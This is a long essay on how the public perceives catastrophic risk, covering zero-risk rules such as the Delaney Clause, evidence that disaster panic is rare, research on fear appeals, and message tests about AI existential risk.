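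The psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated many hazards on a list of traits. People who thought a hazard could kill many at once also tended to think it uncontrollable, involuntary, usually fatal and a threat to future generations, a group of traits Slovic labelled dread. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted the government to reduce it and regulate it strictly. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies. Experts, whose ratings mostly followed the expected number of deaths, ranked it twentieth.

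Someone can dread a technology, however, and still want it slowed rather than stopped, as Americans told CBS News about AI in September 2026.

Slovic thought dread partly reflected reasonable values. A person may object more to a risk that someone else imposes on her, or that falls on her grandchildren, than to an equal risk she chooses to run. Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) concluded that sensible law would follow the statistics rather than ordinary people's fears. He accepted that it matters who bears a risk and how much they suffer, but he thought probability neglect explained much of the public's disagreement with experts about dangers like nuclear power and terrorism. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) replied that people's views of risk express their ideas about how society should be organised. If so, a government that hands these decisions to experts is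 taking a side in a political dispute.

Philip Tetlock studied values that people refuse to trade for money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Readers condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

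A politician who defends a flexible policy has to say that a stricter safety limit would cost too much for the extra lives it would save. Some voters will object to her comparing lives with money at all, and better estimates of the risk will not satisfy them. Tetlock thought that officials could soften the objection by describing the trade as one of lives against other lives. A health minister can often do this honestly, because money spent on one danger is not available for another.

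### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress wrote a zero-risk rule into American food law. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. The ban applied at any dose, however small the risk or large the benefit.

The rule was easier to defend then than later. Nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, and chemists could detect only fairly large traces. As their instruments improved, the rule came to forbid much smaller risks. In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow a cosmetic dye that was subject to a similar clause for colourings, because it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the law contained no exception for trivial risks.

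The Delaney Clause could also make food more dangerous. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) pointed out that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using older, more harmful ones.

The Delaney Clause banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, but ordinary people did not always want it enforced. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after it caused cancer in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within the year Congress had blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. The protesters may have approved of zero risk in food in principle, but they wanted a flexible policy once it threatened something they used every day.

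The Delaney Clause bans food additives found to cause cancer in humans or animals. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and allowed them if there was "a reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm, but it kept the ban for other additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on that ban to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, although it said that the dye caused cancer in male rats through a process that does not occur in humans.

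The Delaney Clause shows how an absolute rule can bind officials for decades after the reasons for it have weakened. It is weaker evidence of what the public wanted, because legislators wrote it and no one knows whether voters would have accepted a less strict rule.

### When a strict rule makes sense

Demanding that a risk be removed entirely can be reasonable, and a voter who does so may understand the risk better than an official who calls it small. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of destroying a society each year, regardless of what happened the year before. The society's chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

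A gambler who keeps making bets that each carry some chance of ruin will eventually lose everything, even if the bets are good on average. Nassim Taleb and colleagues used this reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) to argue that ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits fail for harm that could spread across the world and never be undone, and that anyone who wants to run such a risk should have to prove that it is safe.

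Partial measures can also reduce risk more than a ban that doesn't last. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37% to about 61%. A ban that removed the risk completely for ten years and then collapsed would raise it only to about 40%. A ban that worked perfectly for the whole century would be better than either, so the case for a ban depends heavily on whether governments can keep it in force.

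The risk of irreversible harm gives a government another reason to be strict. Officials usually set a flexible policy partly by trial and error. They can raise a speed limit, count the accidents and lower it again. They cannot correct a policy this way if the first serious accident may do permanent harm. But this is mainly a reason to start with a strict rule, which officials could still loosen if research showed that the danger was smaller than feared.

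A total ban can also be easier to enforce than a limit. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, having earlier considered letting each side keep a hundred warheads. Under a ban, finding one missile is enough to prove a violation, while under a limit of a hundred an inspector who finds one must still work out how many others there are. The advantage disappears if the banned item is easy to hide or hard to tell apart from something legal.

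People may also have to choose without knowing the odds, and Sunstein wrote that they might then do well to focus on the worst case. This concession matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because nobody has reliable figures for the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Someone who ignores an expert's rough guess at a probability is not making the same mistake as someone who ignores the stated odds of an electric shock.

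Sunstein mainly replied that bans create their own risks. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that a rule against taking any serious risk forbids regulation as well as inaction. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. An agency that keeps every doubtful drug off the market will also block some that would have saved lives. He thought people overlook these dangers because they focus only on the one they want to remove.

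The reply also applies to ruin. Suppose that research on dangerous viruses has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a catastrophic pandemic, but the vaccines it produces lower the yearly chance of a natural one by 0.2 percentage points. Banning the research would remove one risk of catastrophe entirely but leave people in more danger overall. If the research lowered the natural risk by only 0.05 points, the ban would make them safer. So when ruin is possible with or without a ban, that possibility alone cannot settle whether to impose one. Sunstein still accepted, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that governments should sometimes pay extra to avoid an irreversible loss.

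### What information and expertise change

Just telling frightened people the odds seems to do little to reassure them. Sunstein reports experiments in which people read about either radioactive waste, which made them indignant, or radon, a natural radioactive gas, which mostly didn't. The indignation raised their sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the actual risk. When the experimenters added comparisons with normal levels of risk, the indignation still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase.

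Reassurance can even backfire. In other studies, people became more worried after discussing a very unlikely danger, although most of what they heard was credible assurance that the risk was tiny. This finding counts against the civil defence chief's hope that discussion might calm people. It is less of a problem for Oppenheimer, who expected anxiety and was concerned with a danger that was not tiny.

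People seem to respond better to information about what they would have to give up for a precaution. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers, who would have to queue and pay most often, were willing to give up less time and money than others to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. The saccharin protests fit this pattern. A government that wants support for partial measures might therefore do better to explain what people would lose under a ban than to repeat how unlikely the disaster is. Neither approach is likely to persuade someone who objects to trading lives for money.

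Experts are less prone to some of these effects, but not immune. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked experienced psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The two wordings give the same probability, but the second makes it easier to picture someone getting hurt.

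*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, argues that governments also give up too much to eliminate small risks, partly because they must answer to frightened citizens and partly because of their own tendencies. The landfill survey supports the second explanation. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the zero-risk preference most often, and economists and waste experts showed it least often. Fewer than one in ten of the legislators surveyed replied, so those who did may not have been typical. But if other legislators resemble them, a legislature may pass a rule requiring zero risk without any pressure from voters.

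## Whether warnings of disaster cause panic

In 1957 the Planning Board worried that frank talk about nuclear war might make Americans hysterical. Sociologists had by then spent several years looking for hysteria in real disasters. According to *Disaster Research*, military interest in how civilians might react to nuclear and biological attack had led to support for this research, and the key project ran at the University of Chicago from 1950 to 1954. The researchers found very little hysteria.

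How much panic researchers find depends partly on how they define it. In the strict sense, people panic only when fear drives them to do something both selfish and harmful. A woman who hears on the radio about a leak at a chemical works ten miles away would be panicking if fear made her drive round a roadblock into the path of the ambulances. Officials are apt to use the word more loosely. They may say she is panicking if she feels sick with fear all day, takes her children to her sister's house, buys all the bottled water she can carry, or joins a march to close the works. Taking the children away is a precaution, even if the leak turns out to be harmless. Buying all the water may leave her neighbours short, but she can do it calmly. The march is political action, and a government that treats the marchers as hysterical will try to soothe them when they want an answer.

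### What researchers found in disasters

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli studied disasters for half a century and co-founded the Disaster Research Center, whose researchers went to the scenes of floods, earthquakes, explosions and fires and interviewed people who had been there. After nearly 700 field studies, he told Lee Clarke that he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic (quoted in Clarke's *Panic*, 2002). In his review *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), Quarantelli wrote that when panic does occur, it usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly.

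The evidence from bombed cities is similar. American investigators who studied German and Japanese cities after the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Clarke also cites Irving Janis's *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951), which found little panic in the Japanese response to the atomic attacks. But the people of Hiroshima had never heard of an atomic bomb, so their behaviour is better evidence of how people act after a nuclear attack than of how they would act after years of warnings about one.

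Clarke describes a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits when the staff told them to leave. Most filed calmly towards the two side doors. When smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but few fought or shoved weaker people aside. Clarke thought panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner.

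People who hear a warning often do too little. In a 1951 study that Mawson (2005) cites in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, only 12% to 25% of adults fled on learning that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was about to hit. Mawson argues that frightened people look for the people and places they know, even if this keeps them in danger. In wartime England, many parents kept their children with them in the cities rather than send them to the countryside. *Everyone for themselves*, which draws on interviews with 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, concluded that sharing a danger can give strangers in a crowd a common identity, which encourages them to help one another.

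These methods have weaknesses. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to say statistically how rare panic is. Interviews leave out the people who died, and a survivor who climbed over a stranger may not mention it. Estimates also depend on how researchers define panic. Running from a fire usually makes sense to the person running, so a researcher who counts only irrational flight will find almost none. But the many accounts of people helping one another do not depend on the definition.

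### The Martian broadcast

The best-known evidence that a warning can cause mass panic is a radio play that Orson Welles broadcast on 30 October 1938. It presented a version of *The War of the Worlds* as news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and the next day's newspapers reported terror across the United States.

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate (2013) that almost nobody panicked at the 1938 radio broadcast of The War of the Worlds. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening to ask what they were listening to. Only 2% named the play or something like it, and none said they were listening to a news broadcast. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make it look irresponsible.

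Much larger figures come from *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) by Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton. He relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, when people had already had time to read about the supposed panic. The poll's estimate of the audience was more than twice any other, although it also covered homes without telephones, which the ratings company had missed. Mawson reports that Cantril estimated 6 to 12 million people listened, that 28% of them believed the broadcast was news, and that 70% of those believers were excited or afraid. Even on these figures, only about one listener in five was both fooled and frightened. Quarantelli, also citing Cantril's study, reports that only 12% of the audience ever gave the story even remote credence.

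Cantril also counted people as frightened without establishing what they did. Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* notes that he never defined "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", none of which means the same as "panicked". According to Mawson, most of the frightened people who believed the broadcast contacted relatives and friends rather than fleeing. Quarantelli adds that Cantril's stories of wild flight came from newspapers, not from his survey. The Princeton researchers asked six New York hospitals about the broadcast, and none had a record of a patient brought in because of it.

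Some listeners were certainly terrified. Two per cent of American households was still several hundred thousand homes, and a few people may have behaved very badly without anyone recording it.

Cantril's study has some bearing on the claim that ignorance causes panic. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) explains that the study's most celebrated finding was that listeners with more "critical ability" tended to check the story against other evidence. Cantril connected this ability with education. Education may therefore have helped people recognise a false report, but the finding doesn't show whether it would have made them act more sensibly on a true one.

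In the 1970s, a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers then surveyed 1,089 people. Fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, about 1% had done anything about it, usually by contacting family or neighbours, and none had fled. But the survey reached at most about a hundred believers, so even if 1% of all believers had fled, there is a fair chance it would have included none of them.

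### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, creating a real but invisible danger. The utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was. Clarke reports that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". State officials passed on the company's reassurances, but later that day said the situation was more complex than the company had led them to believe.

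On Friday 30 March, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Nearby schools closed. Engineers worried about a large hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel, and officials considered evacuating almost a third of a million people. They advised only a few thousand to go, but more than 100,000 left.

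ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* calls the residents who left "panic-stricken". It also reports that the escaped radiation had a negligible effect on physical health, so leaving turned out to protect almost nobody. But on the Friday, when families had to decide whether to leave, even the experts did not know what the reactor would do.

A mother who lived six miles from the plant with a seven-year-old had just learned that a four-year-old five miles from it was in enough danger to leave. She had little reason to think the danger stopped at five miles or at school age. Leaving meant a long drive and a few days away from home, but staying could have exposed her child to radiation, and the people telling her not to worry had already been wrong.

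Some of the gap between the number of people advised to leave and the number who left can be explained without fear. A pregnant woman who followed the governor's advice would probably have taken her husband and older children with her. Mawson cites research showing that families tend to evacuate together, so more people would have left than were advised to even if everyone had done what the governor wanted.

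The departures were therefore mostly a reasonable precaution. People were afraid, and distress was greatest among those who lived near the plant or had small children, but it did not last long. Most evacuees were able to go home by 4 April. It is harder to say how far the contradictory statements caused the exodus, because a consistent and honest announcement that the reactor was badly damaged might also have persuaded many people to leave, perhaps on the Wednesday.

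### Officials who fear the public

Officials who expect disorder may withhold information or use force against people who would otherwise have behaved well. Sociologists call this elite panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. They drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, and described their argument as "evocative, not definitive". In an earlier article, Clarke attributed 130 deaths at a football match in Ghana in 2001 to officials, though others had blamed a stampede. Police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked.

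*Scrap the Myth of Panic*, from The Scholar's Stage, suggests that leaders are prone to this because the public judges them by how they handle a disaster, when they have the least control over events and often know little about what is happening.

But the term "elite panic" can be used as loosely as "panic". An official who plays down a danger may be worried about the economy or his own reputation, or may have misjudged the danger. In the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, Mayor Bill de Blasio urged New Yorkers to go about their lives, and he later said that he had wanted to avoid panic. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the virus down for the same reason. Both men also had reasons to want shops and offices to stay open, and a wish to prevent panic is a more flattering explanation than an error of judgement.

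Whatever the mayor's motive, New Yorkers who believed him had less reason to stay at home while the virus was spreading through the city. Later that month he closed the schools and had to explain why his advice had changed so much.

Fear of hoarding led to a different mistake. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He said that masks did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. Hospitals were running short, so he was right to worry about supplies. But in April the government recommended that everyone wear a face covering, and people who remembered the earlier advice had a reason to doubt the new advice. Adams could have asked people to leave the masks for nurses without saying that masks would not help them. Nobody can say how much this reduced trust, because Americans also divided over the pandemic along party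 lines.

Clarke gives a less political example of lost trust. While destroying its old chemical weapons, the US Army said that none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and Army representatives said afterwards that there had been no danger to the surrounding communities. University of Arizona researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. If there is a large release, those people may ignore the Army's instructions. An official whom nobody believes cannot rely on people to follow advice voluntarily, and may have to choose between issuing orders and doing nothing.

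### When sensible acts add up to harm

People can behave calmly and still cause a disaster together. Imagine a bank with 100 customers who have deposited $1,000 each. It keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. It can repay everyone if nobody hurries, but if all the customers want their money today, it has to sell its loans quickly, perhaps for half their value. That leaves it with $60,000, so the first 60 people in the queue get all their money and the last 40 get nothing. A customer who expects the others to queue therefore has good reason to join them. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) showed how such a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

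Frank disclosure can start a bank run. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost money on bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank collapsed. Most of the money was above the limit for federal deposit insurance, so customers who waited risked losing it.

Bank runs are the best evidence for officials who fear frankness, because a warning that a bank is weak can cause it to fail, whereas a hurricane warning doesn't strengthen the hurricane. Before the year 2000, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to take their money out of banks. Clarke counts this among officials' exaggerated fears of panic, but Greenspan could have worried without thinking Americans were irrational, since each of them might want some extra cash in case the computers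 failed. The Federal Reserve had extra banknotes printed so that people who wanted cash could get it.

Shortages work much like bank runs. In September 2021 British drivers heard that a lack of lorry drivers had closed some petrol stations. Ministers said there was plenty of fuel and asked people to buy as usual, but many drivers filled their tanks early and thousands of stations ran dry. Drivers who believed the ministers could still expect others to rush to buy, which gave them a reason to do the same. Deposit insurance and full warehouses work better than reassurance because they remove the advantage of withdrawing money or buying goods before others do.

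Alarms can also kill people when there is no attack. In March 1943, after an air-raid siren, some people fell while going down a dark staircase to a shelter at Bethnal Green in London. The crush killed 173, although no bombs fell there that night. A crowd can crush people without panicking if those at the back keep moving because they don't know that someone has fallen, though people often blame panic for such disasters.

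Repeated false alarms do harm more slowly, because people stop listening. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. These areas may differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that fewer people there took shelter.

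### Whether a distant danger can start a rush

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists conditions that must usually coincide before people panic: they think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People also need some hope of escape. Quarantelli notes that people trapped in a sunken submarine do not panic, because they have nowhere to run. Even when danger is near and escape routes are closing, people do not always flee, and Mawson thinks they are less likely to flee if they are with friends or relatives.

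A rush on banks or shops can happen without this fear. It needs something scarce that goes to whoever comes first, and people who expect others to want it too.

A warning that nuclear war or an AI disaster may come within ten years meets few of these conditions. There is no exit to run to, and most people could gain little by acting an hour before their neighbours. A rush is more likely if the warning points to something that people can buy or withdraw. A pandemic warning, for instance, could set off a run on masks, and a government that expected this could stockpile them before giving the warning.

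A slow danger is much more likely to produce the false-alarm problem. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will not happen in the next ten years. Officials who accurately warned of it would probably look wrong for the whole decade, and might find it harder to get people to listen to their next warning.

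## What frightening messages change in the people who hear them

People who hear that a catastrophe may come within ten years may worry more, sign a petition, write to a legislator or decide not to think about it, though few will flee or rush to withdraw their money. Psychologists have studied reactions to such warnings mainly through experiments on *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat they face. Most of the experiments concern health, but some more recent ones cover climate change and AI.

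### First the threat, then the remedy

In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, still one of the leading accounts of how fear appeals work. According to the model, people who hear a warning make two judgments, one after the other.

Suppose a woman gets a leaflet warning that radon gas may be seeping into her house. She first judges the threat, which depends on how bad lung cancer would be and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems slight, she thinks no more about it. If it seems serious, she then judges what Witte called efficacy, which is whether the fan that the leaflet recommends would get rid of the gas and whether she could afford and install it. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she deals with the danger by buying the fan.

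If she thinks the fan is useless or that she can't afford it, she is still frightened but sees no way to deal with the cause, so she deals with her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, tell herself that her parents lived in the house for forty years without harm, or decide that the leaflet exaggerates to sell fans. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the similar example of drivers who doubt that they can stop texting at the wheel and persuade themselves that they can text safely.

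On this account, a more frightening message makes people act only if they believe in the remedy. Otherwise it gives them more fear to suppress. The Planning Board had reasoned similarly when it asked for stronger civil defence first. In Witte's terms, the civil defence chief's advice about fallout was an efficacy message.

Political dangers fit the model less neatly than radon does, because citizens cannot reduce the risk of nuclear war on their own, as a homeowner can reduce radon by installing a fan. A citizen has to believe that some policy would reduce the danger, that her government might adopt it and that her own vote or letter would help. If she doubts all of this, as she reasonably could, the model predicts that she will turn away from the subject, which is the apathy that the Planning Board feared. The model does not predict whether people who believe in a remedy will prefer an absolute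 policy or a flexible one. That presumably depends a good deal on which remedies the speaker mentions.

### What the health experiments show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants, more than any earlier review. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who received a fear appeal would therefore score higher than about 61% of the people who received a milder message or none. In the 21 samples that compared several levels of fear, very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

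Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could carry it out. Messages without this assurance had a weaker effect in the same direction. So the review supports Witte's view that efficacy matters, but gives little support to the fear that a warning without a remedy will do harm.

Another review came closer to Witte's full account. A proper test of that account needs at least four versions of a message, one for each combination of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that met this standard and also measured people's later behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, by 0.71.

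The two reviews disagree about what happens when a frightening message offers no remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared studies whose messages gave an assurance with studies whose messages did not, but the two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem but had only six studies. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes an ongoing dispute among specialists, in which one side thinks fear appeals work only in very rare cases, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using them.

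The dispute persists partly because researchers seldom observe behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

Frightening messages may not even change what people intend to do. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article about Covid-19 felt more threatened than those who read a milder one, but were no more determined to take precautions. The test was weak, however, because the difference in how threatened people felt was tiny and the researchers also failed to change people's belief that the precautions worked.

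These results are far removed from public policy on catastrophic risk. The participants in Tannenbaum's samples were on average 23 years old, and typical messages urged them to wear bicycle helmets, use condoms or get screened for cancer. Fear appeals were also more effective when they recommended something people need to do only once. This is mildly encouraging for petition campaigns, but less so for a government that needs voters to support a costly policy for twenty years.

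### Gloom about the climate

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire warnings about global warming conflict with many people's belief that the world is fair. They gave people an article that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Readers who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the gloomy ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, the researchers led some people to think of the world as just, then showed them a gloomy video. These people became more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions.

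Both samples were small. The two endings differed in how gloomy they were and in whether they offered a remedy, so the results fit Witte's model about as well as Feinberg and Willer's.

A far larger trial, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, compared eleven kinds of message or exercise in 63 countries. A bleak account of the damage that climate change is doing made people more willing to share climate information on social media, and had a larger effect on sharing than anything else in the trial. But people who read it did less of a tedious number-checking task that would have earned money for planting trees. Some may have felt that trees were useless against so large a danger, or they may have had less patience left for a dull task.

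A legislator who judges public opinion by her social media feed could overestimate how much support a gloomy campaign has won her. Sharing an alarming post takes almost no effort, and some of the people who share it may not be willing to pay a carbon tax if she proposes one.

The trial also measured support for climate policies such as carbon taxes and better public transport. Of the exercises tested, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised support the most, although the effect was small. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 participants instead read either a factual climate report or a letter that an AI system had written in the voice of a person or child from the future. The letters did not raise support for climate policies or donations to a reforestation charity any more than the report did. Perhaps writing a letter involves people more than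 reading one does. The second study also set a harder test, because its comparison group had learned about the climate too.

### When people dislike the remedy

Witte's model suggests that a warning should come with a remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that some remedies make people less likely to believe the warning. They gave Republicans and Democrats a scientific statement about rising temperatures, followed by a remedy based on either government regulation or the free market. Republicans were much less likely to accept the statement when the remedy was regulation, while the choice of remedy made little difference among Democrats.

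Democrats' views on the climate may simply be more settled, since a proposed solution did affect how people on the left judged another problem. Supporters of gun control thought violent burglaries were less of a problem after reading that the answer was to let householders have guns.

In Witte's model, people dismiss a danger because they think nothing will work against it. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study may have thought that regulation would work but disliked it for other reasons, so reassuring them that it was effective would not have helped.

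If Campbell and Kay are right, a campaign that names a total ban as the only answer to a danger may lose people who would have accepted a milder rule. A voter who hates the government closing industries may decide that the industry is harmless and then oppose inspections too. A campaign that recommends only inspections could also lose people who distrust inspectors. Campbell and Kay did not compare a ban with a partial measure, so their experiments don't show which loss would be larger.

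### Headlines about AI

Critics often say that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

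The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also asked for ratings out of ten, which rose by 0.31 points. That increase is proportionally smaller and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's many hypotheses.

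Worry about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential headlines thought those harms would matter somewhat less, but the result was borderline and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

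Participants in every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones, but that both would have about the same impact if they happened. These impact ratings are hard to take literally, since human extinction would be much worse than biased hiring software. Participants may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious, or may not have stopped to imagine extinction. Either way, the size of the disaster does not seem to have made them overlook its odds.

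The experiments, run in the first half of 2024, measured how a few minutes of reading affected people's beliefs immediately afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI and whether they supported various AI policies. The article focuses on beliefs about risk and does not report those results in its main text, so it leaves open whether the headlines increased demand for any kind of regulation.

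### The weakest theme in a message test

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

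Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well but cannot show whether any of them works. Participants had to choose favourites and reject others, even if all 18 messages left them unmoved or all 18 made them want to act. There was no control group, and the study did not test whether people would take action, such as signing a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could also pull down the theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because people disliked one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

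Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or existential risk. The researchers suspected that global tensions had raised the score. Still, such weapons can kill on a catastrophic scale, so the size of the harm was probably not what put people off existential risk. People may have found a weapon easier to picture.

The winning theme, the threat to people's jobs, also has a weakness. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be compelling without leading people to ask policymakers to act.

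Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper openly argues for getting the public to demand AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the foundation's earlier research had pointed towards everyday concerns, and a team that expects one theme to do best may unintentionally write better messages for it.

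### Making a remote danger feel close

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI catastrophe. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for this with AI.

Terror management theory concerns how people defend themselves against the thought of dying. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions about fear appeals that mention death, which were used in 89 of their 248 samples. The data supported none of the predictions. But participants in an experiment have to read what the researcher gives them, while people at home can change the channel, so experiments may miss this kind of avoidance.

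The third reason has to account for *The Day After*, a television film that about 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. It followed ordinary families in and around Kansas City through a nuclear war, ended with a statement that a real war would probably be worse, and offered viewers hardly any remedy. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak studied its effect on attitudes to nuclear war in *Fallout from The Day After* (1989), which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as evidence that the film mobilised the public.

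A study of attitudes is limited evidence for this claim, because someone can come away from a film more horrified by nuclear war and still do nothing about it. Viewers may also have thought nuclear war would be horrible before they watched. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast and found that opinions on defence and arms control hardly changed. However, the film had been publicised for weeks, and some people may have changed their minds before they saw it.

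Trippenbach and colleagues think the film succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. But few viewers in Kansas had seen a bombed city in person. The film showed them farms, a hospital and a university town that looked like their own. If this familiarity made the danger feel real, a film-maker could do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

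In two experiments from October 2026, reported in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested a similar idea with less drastic dangers. They had people write a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

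In both experiments, writing about their own lives made people feel that the problem was closer than reading did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with reading, writing raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the increase for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

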